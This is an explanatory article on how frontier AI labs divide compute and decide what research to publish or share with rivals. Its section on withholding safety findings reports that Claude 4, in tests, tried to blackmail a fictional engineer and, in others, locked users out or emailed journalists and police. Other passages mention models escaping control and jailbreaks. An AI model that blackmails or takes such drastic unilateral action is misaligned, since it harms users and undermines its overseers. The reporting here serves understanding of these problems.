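# Open research and competition among frontier AI labs

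## How frontier models are built and why their makers compete

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. A few of these companies compete for the same customers and the same chips. They also publish papers on training methods, studies of how models go wrong, safety documents and, since late 2026, charts of their own progress, any of which can help a competitor. One question is whether labs can share research without competition distorting what they study, publish and promise. Another is whether a lab should spend its computing power on training larger models or on automated research, in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments or choose the direction of the work.

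### How a model is trained

Training a language model begins with pretraining, the largest stage. Developers feed the model an enormous body of writing and code and adjust it to better predict the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in the field are ways of using what this simple process produces.

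Labs track the process with pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average error of the model's predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

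L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 scores 1.39 on that word, and one that gave it 0.5 scores 0.69, so lower is better. The score measures how well a model predicts words, not whether it succeeds at any task, though Raschka is struck by how well it tracks the performance users perceive.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good answers or completed tasks. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

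The relative importance of pretraining and later training has shifted. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pretraining had supplied nearly all of that ability. Labs have since developed reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make models work through a problem at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI points out that the same amount of compute adds different amounts of capability at different stages.

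Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses to train, study and run models. More compute generally makes a better model, and so do better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) credits improved pretraining methods with greatly reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and catalogues 36 such improvements in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3. Unlike chips, a method can pass to a rival in a few pages of text.

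### Three uses of compute

A lab can use its compute to serve customers, to do capability research (work meant to make models more capable) or to do safety research (work meant to make models less likely to cause harm or escape human control). The lab's research share is the fraction of its compute that goes to capability research, including training new models.

The two kinds of research are hard to separate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that labs disclose how they divide their compute, counts any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities”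 for the purpose of pacing?*, also deliberately favor a broad definition. They think it is better to count some harmless work as capability research than to miss real capability research, because companies under a limit would have a motive to relabel their projects.

Nobody outside the labs has exact figures for how they divide compute between research and development (R&D) and serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after R&D took the larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports of the company's finances to estimate that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, which puts R&D at about 60%. It calls these estimates somewhat speculative. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had far fewer customers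 to serve, had to disclose their finances when they went public in January 2026. R&D took about 79% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first three quarters of 2025 and about 95% of Z.ai's in the first half.

These R&D totals include a small amount of safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers one week in July. Safety work took about 6% of R&D compute that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, and research driven by AI systems took about 12%. If the 60% R&D share from 2025 still held, safety research used less than 4% of Anthropic's combined compute for R&D and customers.

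Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most R&D compute goes to experiments and other development work rather than to training the models that labs eventually release. Much of a lab's research budget buys knowledge of what works. If the lab publishes that knowledge, a rival can skip many of the trials that led to it.

### Who competes, and for what

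Epoch AI tracks five leading developers. The table gives its estimates of the compute each one used at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
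| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have led. By another Epoch AI estimate, all five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, because cloud customers, recommender systems and smaller developers also use a great deal. The order may have changed during 2026. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year compared with threefold for OpenAI's.

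Chips are scarce enough that rivals rent them from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and lease the rest from cloud companies, including Google, whose own lab competes with both. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Labs also need researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. A lab short of either wastes some of the other, which is one reason labs bid hard for both.

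Labs need outside capital to pay for all this. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), an October report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes OpenAI trying to raise about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could draw investors away. Xie Siyuan, an investor quoted in the report, says large corporate customers tend to prefer the most advanced closed models. Xie expects users to drift towards mid-range models while the profits go to the leaders. If that is right, second place is worth much less than first, even when the models are close in quality.

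A lead of a few months is valuable partly because a flagship model has only months, not years, to earn back its costs. In a study of whether AI companies can become profitable, Epoch AI dates GPT-5's life as OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025. Over those months, OpenAI took in about $6 billion from everything it sold and spent about $4 billion running its models. Its R&D compute for the whole year was projected to cost $9 billion. With such a short commercial life, a two-month delay loses much of the time a model has to earn money. Epoch AI believes that market pressure led OpenAI to pass up a slower route for GPT-5 that would have used more compute.

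A lab that hurries also puts other labs at risk. If its model does serious damage, part of the harm falls on them, and the hurrying lab has no commercial reason to count that part. Economists call harm of this kind an externality, and the part of the danger that a lab ignores in this way is a hazard externality. A lab can respond by pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than it could, but a lab that paces alone may lose its customers. A common rule, a limit on development that binds every lab at once, would remove that disadvantage. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the idea to the caution flag in motor racing, which requires all drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. Siegler thought in August 2026 that the labs were behaving as if the flag were out, though no formal agreement required it.

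### What a lab can release

"Openness" covers several kinds of release, and they help rivals in different ways.

A paper on methods helps other labs most directly. It raises their algorithmic efficiency, so they can train a better model on the same chips, and it spares them the failed experiments. A safety finding, such as a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, mainly helps other labs make their own models less dangerous. The publishing lab also benefits, because it bears some of the harm when a rival's model fails. But some safety methods also make a better product, for instance by improving accuracy, which customers pay for. OpenAI credited the last stage of GPT-4's training, which it described as alignment, with making the model more factual as well as better behaved.

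A model has open weights when anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers set during training. Competitors can then use and adapt the model without paying to develop it, although the weights do not reveal the training data or method. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's safety features, which is the main objection to releasing weights.

A system card is the safety document a lab publishes with a model. The one for GPT-4 described risks in areas such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, and the steps OpenAI had taken against them, including adversarial testing by subject experts. A rival can use a system card as a list of hazards to check and precautions to copy, but it learns much less about how to build the model.

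Labs closely guard figures about their own progress, even when the figures don't reveal how it was achieved. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss measurements, published in November 2026, give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Kaplan, who answered with Anthropic's curve in December, remarked that labs rarely share such data. The figures can show a rival which research directions are worth pursuing. Raschka took OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining was still improving, and a competitor unsure whether to fund another large pretraining run could draw the same conclusion at no cost. The same concern affects outside evaluations. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

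A lab also chooses when to release something and to whom, so *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) considers content, timing and distribution separately. A lab can share a finding with a few trusted groups first, or with everyone after a delay that gives others time to prepare defences.

### How publication narrowed, 2017 to 2024

Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, recounts that for about a decade technology companies hired academics with high pay and a promise that they could go on publishing. The labs' practice has since changed. The best-known result of that period was a 2017 Google paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer. Even then, openness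 was incomplete. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe a field with strong norms of sharing in which few labs released enough code, data and detail for anyone to repeat their work easily. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, out of concern about malicious uses. Many prominent researchers objected, and one suggested that the decision was either futile or a bid for publicity.

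When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition as well as safety as reasons for withholding technical details. Its report left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on what to disclose. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) objected that almost everything needed to understand the architecture was missing, and suggested from the report's chart of loss against compute that the base model had around 1.1 trillion parameters. By February 2024, Albergotti found, the top companies were asking staff to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Google had shared little about how its Gemini models worked, and it tightened DeepMind's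 publication rules in 2025. Meta still released its research and the weights of its Llama models. Anthropic said it would publish all of its safety research, but it withheld findings on capabilities for competitive reasons.

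## Why labs publish research and why they hold it back

### How a lab decides

The researchers who develop a method are usually the ones who want to publish it. A paper carries their names, and people outside the company, including future employers, can judge them by it. Managers then decide whether the company also gains. Researchers at Google DeepMind need several approvals to publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary of Financial Times reporting. A lab's reviewers can approve a paper unchanged, delay it, block it or have the authors cut details.

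Publishing helps a lab recruit. Some researchers take a job partly because they can publish there, so a lab that forbids publishing has to offer them something else, such as higher pay or shares. Publishing can also make a lab's methods standard, in which case other people's tools and improvements will fit its models.

Outsiders can find errors that a lab missed, especially when they have the code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) cites a replication study in which independent researchers reproduced six of seven papers that came with both code and data, but only five of fifteen that came with data alone. The samples are tiny, but the result is plausible. Labs face an awkward choice about releasing code, because rivals can also use it to run the method.

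The main drawback of publishing is that rivals can copy the method. The usual example is the Transformer, which Google published and OpenAI then built on. Google patented parts of the technology, but 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"), quotes Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, as saying that nobody has paid Google for it. Rivals can learn which idea deserves their compute even from a paper without code or settings. Some papers also make the lab's own product look bad.

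How much a lab loses by publishing depends on how long the secret would have lasted anyway. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people at top labs said secrecy hardly affects progress, because staff change companies so fast that the research might as well be public. But Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, believed the retreat from open research was slowing the field, though he put no figure on it. Each view may hold for a different kind of knowledge. A researcher who changes jobs can explain an idea to one new employer, but a paper reaches every lab and university at once and can include the details that people forget.

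### Google DeepMind's rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

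DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons in which Gemini did badly against competitors. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, DeepMind did not want to seem hostile. Research on a rival's weaknesses can be safety research, and withholding safety research raises other problems.

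DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. It acknowledged that the policy had changed, so nobody disputes that stricter rules exist, but the reasons for blocking particular papers come only from anonymous staff.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for about four months, so a paper held for six months could describe a model that its maker has already replaced. The delay lets the company keep its advantage while the method matters most and still get some credit later, but it is worse for the author because another group may publish the same idea first. One researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was a "career killer".

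ITdaily traces the change back two years, to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and teams working on Gemini products began to get more resources than research teams. After the merger, former employees told Sifted that its effects on research far from any product were still unclear.

### How much each lab publishes

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted generative-AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They split credit for each paper by its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper. On this measure, Google DeepMind published 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62.

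The count excludes system cards but includes research posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, so publishing there instead of in journals does not lower their totals. It probably understates Meta's output, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website. It also does not adjust for a lab's size or age, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Even so, the gap of fifteen to one between DeepMind and OpenAI is too wide for these flaws to explain. DeepMind's output fell steeply from 2023 to 2024, before the Financial Times reported the embargo. That drop is consistent with a gradual change after the merger, but it may also partly reflect delays in adding recent papers to databases.

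A July 2026 study that drew more attention found that most leading AI startups had never taken the lead on a scientific paper. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how scientists work, and his colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints only if a company researcher was first or corresponding author, which they took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. They found 2,077 such publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

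More than half of the companies had no papers that met the test. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI received almost 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the test. In 2025 the unicorns together accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers.

The study understates what AI companies make public. Its authorship rule excludes papers on which company staff played a smaller part, and its search did not cover blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said many startups prefer those formats because peer review can take months or years. The sample also includes no long-established technology companies such as Google or Microsoft, so the study cannot show that startups publish less than older firms. The count by Strauss and colleagues is better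 evidence for that claim.

Some companies outside AI also publish little research. In an earlier analysis described by Healthcare Dive, Stanford researchers found no highly cited medical papers from 22 of 47 health-care companies that were or had been unicorns.

Published AI papers have meanwhile become more open. Coakley and colleagues used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, and found that the share of empirical papers offering both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The top labs could still have become more secretive over this period, because the sample leaves out any research they didn't publish.

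### Whether the rules drove researchers away

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of these hires in the region covering Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

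The timing is weak evidence. The comparison starts two years before the Financial Times reported the embargo, and two end points cannot show whether the decline sped up after the rules changed.

Other labs publish far less than DeepMind and have less trouble keeping staff. The table shows Zeki's figures alongside the paper counts from Strauss and colleagues.

| Lab | Papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
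|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 64 | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 62 | 22 (2025) | 152% |

The hiring ratio rises when a company grows faster, even if its employees are just as likely to leave. Hires per departure equal the sum of the growth and departure rates, divided by the departure rate. If DeepMind and Anthropic each lost 10% of their staff every year, then at the growth rates in the table DeepMind would make 3.7 hires per departure and Anthropic 16.2. Much of the gap between the labs may therefore come from their different growth rates, and slower hiring may explain part of the fall at DeepMind.

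Where people went after leaving DeepMind is better evidence of why they left. Of those who left in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. People who mainly wanted to publish capability research would be unlikely to choose either company. But DeepMind's publication rules could still have pushed them out. Someone who accepted lower pay there in exchange for the freedom to publish would no longer have that reason to accept it once the freedom was gone. They might then move to Anthropic for its shares, and no data set would distinguish them from someone who left only for money.

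A better test would compare researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with colleagues whose papers did not. Zeki's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, while DeepMind was growing stronger in robotics and in machine learning for science. Because the embargo covered generative AI, it could explain this pattern by driving people away, but so could rivals bidding hardest for language-model specialists. If DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, although Nolan calls the change a net loss.

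Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) adds three missed release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and a public fight with employees over defence contracts. Changes in the work itself also mattered. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left. The lab reassigned most of the original authors in the year to July 2026, some of them to Gemini projects. A biologist moved to Gemini loses the chance to work on biology as well as a quick route to publication.

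The best evidence against DeepMind's publication rules is direct testimony, reported by ITdaily, that they were the immediate reason some researchers left. DeepMind probably lost people over the rules, but Zeki's data cannot show how many. Even with monthly figures, the effect of the rules would be hard to separate from that of other discontent, because DeepMind tightened publication as part of the same turn towards products that caused much of that discontent. Each researcher who joins a rival also takes some of the knowledge that the embargo protects.

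### Why some labs still publish their methods

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and the methods that only one company knows are part of what it sells. Other companies have released their models' weights with long descriptions of the training. Barnett could catalogue the improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 because both companies had published them.

Meta benefited considerably from its first Llama releases. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) counts about 15,800 citations of the original Llama paper and more than 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version. More than 60 peer-reviewed studies used Llama derivatives to develop safety methods, several of which were later used in closed frontier models. Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its own paid model service. These figures come from a paper arguing that governments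 should require such releases. They also transfer poorly to OpenAI or Anthropic, because Meta makes its money from advertising and can afford to give a model away.

Chinese companies regularly contributed to AI conferences before their open models became well known. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits Alibaba with 544 papers, Tencent with 203, Huawei with 80 and Baidu with 44. These counts are evidence of regular publishing but not a reliable ranking, because the same list gives Google only 57 papers, far fewer than other counts do.

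The current motives of Chinese labs are easier to infer from their position than to document. A lab behind the leaders gives away less by publishing, because the leaders already know much of what it has found. It may also have fewer customers to lose, as was the case for MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. Foreign companies that would not send their data to a Chinese service can run a downloaded model on their own machines, and a detailed report helps them trust and adapt it. Once the weights are public, anyone can see the model's architecture, so the report reveals little beyond the training recipe. In return, the lab gets users, attention and a better chance of hiring good researchers.

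If this account is right, openness depends on a lab's place in the market and may not last. A Chinese lab that took the lead, or came to depend on selling access to its best model, would have the same reasons for secrecy as OpenAI, which published more of its research when it had fewer products to sell.

### Ordinary business or a loss to science

Companies in most industries keep their methods to themselves, and few people object. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still own it, because patents protect it. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, has said that AI companies often gain very little by disclosing a technical advance. Hassabis called the decline in sharing a shame but "understandable" given the commercial pressure.

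Most researchers surveyed in 2019 did not consider full disclosure a duty. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the responses of 524 people who had published at two leading conferences, 17% of those contacted. While 84% thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. A majority, 59%, supported review before publication for work that might do harm. This shows some support for holding papers back, but the question was about danger to the public, whereas DeepMind's embargo protects Google from competitors.

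Secrecy may also benefit safety, since published methods help everyone build more powerful models. Hassabis told Albergotti that slower progress "may be a good thing". But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI research can speed up the development of dangerous models whether its authors publish it or keep it secret.

Critics reply that AI companies no longer have an ordinary company's role in science. Eastwood reports that industry has taken over basic AI research that universities used to lead, because it has more compute and data. When universities were at the frontier, they could rediscover and publish what a company had kept secret, but few now have the computing power to try. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects this "compute divide" with a second problem, that scientists in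 other fields increasingly use proprietary models they cannot inspect, which makes their results harder to reproduce.

Under its new rules, DeepMind is more likely to withhold methods for training language models, and results about how well those models work, than another AlphaFold. The embargo covers strategic work on generative AI, and DeepMind has been expanding in machine learning for science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, warned, however, that DeepMind would be less ready to release another AlphaFold under the rules.

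Ioannidis asks how anyone can know whether AI companies' claims are true if the companies leave no scientific record. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a blood-testing company later exposed as a fraud, had no peer-reviewed research behind it. The comparison is only partly fair, because customers can try a chatbot and see whether it helps, whereas patients could not check a Theranos blood test. But customers cannot check what a company says about its energy use or safety testing, and other researchers say the shortage of publications makes both harder to assess. Ghosh thinks it matters little whether a company publishes in a journal or on a blog, as long as it releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work. Many companies do not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found the industry withholding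 key information.

Protecting trade secrets is a much better reason to withhold a training method than an embarrassing result. If DeepMind withholds a method, other researchers know less, but what they know is still true. If it ran ten comparisons and published only the six that Gemini won, Gemini would appear to win every time. The other four papers would not help a rival build anything, but customers choosing between models would want to read them.

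## Sharing safety research with competitors

### Why a lab gains when rivals adopt its safeguards

Sharing a safeguard with competitors, unlike sharing a better training method, can protect the lab that shares it. A serious accident at a rival could hurt people anywhere and bring strict laws and public distrust on every lab.

Suppose three labs each have a 2% chance per year of causing an accident that harms everyone, and one of them discovers a safeguard that halves the risk. Without the safeguard, the chance of at least one accident is 5.9%. If the lab keeps its discovery to itself, the chance falls to 4.9%. If all three labs use it, the chance falls to 3.0%, so two-thirds of the possible protection comes from sharing the safeguard. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a lab can benefit from sharing whenever a rival's accident could harm it.

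Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists other benefits. Labs that cooperate can avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's failures, and gain a stake in one another's standards. Felstead still sees a risk that competition will push labs into a "race to the bottom", in which each sacrifices safety to release its next product.

### Why labs may withhold safety findings anyway

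Safety research often uncovers flaws in a lab's own model, and publishing them can bring bad publicity that the lab would have avoided by staying silent. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude 4 that the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test. In other tests, where users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged initiative, the model had locked them out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. Many news articles treated this as a scandal specific to Claude, and some readers thought Anthropic wanted the behaviour, although the company had called it concerning in the system card. Anthropic later ran blackmail tests on 16 models from several developers and found that its rivals' models also attempted blackmail.

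Regulators and courts can also use what a lab publishes. A lab that has written about a danger will struggle to argue later that it did not know about it, and its findings may lead legislators to impose new rules.

Some labs may want to use safety as a selling point. In a 2025 study of self-driving-car companies, Sandhaus and colleagues found that firms kept crash data private partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. AI labs have a similar motive to withhold safety research, but mostly research on everyday failures. A bank cares a great deal whether a model leaks customer data, but it has little reason to pay more for a supplier that slightly lowers the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because everyone else would share that benefit. Labs therefore have little commercial reason to hoard methods that prevent only catastrophes. However, many methods help prevent both everyday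 failures and catastrophes. A monitor that detects a model running unauthorised tasks on a company's computers saves the customer money, and it may also give an early sign that a model is escaping control.

Most unpublished safety work probably has an innocent explanation. Many results are small or negative, or apply only to a lab's internal tools. Preparing a paper takes time that a team could spend on its next experiment. Some findings, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), would also help attackers. The amount of unpublished work is therefore weak evidence about whether a lab is hoarding research.

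Blocking a finished paper is better evidence that a lab is hoarding safety research than a delay in publishing. So is refusing to send rough notes to another lab's safety team, because sending them takes almost no effort. DeepMind's reported decision to hold back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models looks like hoarding, though only anonymous staff have described it. Innocent delays also do harm, because other teams repeat the work and rivals release models without the safeguards it could have provided.

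### When a safety method also improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research and became part of a very successful product. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one in each pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

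Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together introduced a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. In one experiment, they used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and its success drew money and competitors into the field. If OpenAI had kept the method secret, rivals would have had worse chatbots for a while and a weaker way to train them to refuse dangerous requests.

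Whether the method made models more capable depends on the measure. It left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged, but it made models better at following instructions, which customers pay for. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, wrote in 2023 that he was unpersuaded by arguments that this research had done harm, partly because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well for products. If so, publication gave rivals little that they could not have had anyway. A lab has to judge how much a new method would help rivals before deciding whether to publish it.

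The same problem now affects research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise models on work that people cannot easily check. A lab can use a better oversight method to catch a deceptive model or to train a more capable one.

### What the labs say and what their staff say

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing but make it more important to share safety research. Anthropic's statement of purpose, which Felstead quotes, dedicates the company to research on the opportunities and risks of AI but does not specify how much of that research it will publish. DeepMind has said it remains committed to publishing, but the details of its review rules come from its staff.

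The clearest named account comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI. He wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should do more to get the work out. He said the work focused on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. His account is good evidence that a large body of unpublished work exists, but not of why OpenAI kept it internal.

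Anonymous accounts give more evidence about motives but are harder to check. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get over several years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. A former member of the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, recalled being mostly free to publish. Both may be right, since they did different work and the second account may be out of date. A former DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that the company now cared more about products than about publishing results for the public good.

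A senior Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company published safety work even when this hurt it commercially, but did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally free to publish and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort. These accounts fit the innocent explanation, but both people worked at Anthropic at the time.

The former Superalignment researcher said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. That may help labs whose employees live in the same city and know one another, but it is unlikely to help a lab in China.

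### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI companies set up in July 2023, partly to exchange information about risks. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

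- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously

The list suits competitors because a company that learns of a new jailbreak can test its own model against it without learning how the other company trained its model. The list does not include training methods or techniques for making models honest. Because the agreement is voluntary, each company can also withhold information about weaknesses that would embarrass it.

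In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum did not say how many items each company had contributed or which safeguards had changed as a result. The update only partly addressed Felstead's 2025 complaint that the public knew very little about how the sharing worked.

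The Forum also planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The trial could fill a large gap, because neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese lab is a member. The Forum's executive director still listed the same six members in June testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum against Chinese companies that they accused of copying their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg. The three companies shared ways to detect the suspected method, distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This work has a safety purpose because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It also protects the revenue of all three companies, which makes it easier for them to cooperate.

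Legal worries remained, and fear of antitrust law is one reason companies might hesitate to share. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its own internal tests and temporarily relaxed some safeguards around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

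The companies exchanged access to their models, test results and some knowledge of how a competitor looks for problems, but not their models' parameters. Testers sent prompts through an interface and read the replies, so they could observe a failure but not trace it to the training that caused it.

VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. When uncertain, Claude declined to answer more often than OpenAI's models, which made more things up. Neither company could have learned this by testing only its own models, because it needed the other's refusal rate to judge whether its own was high or low.

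The exercise carried limited commercial risk because these models were already public. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. Even so, SQ Magazine notes that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service. A competitor with enough access to test a model thoroughly can also study or copy it.

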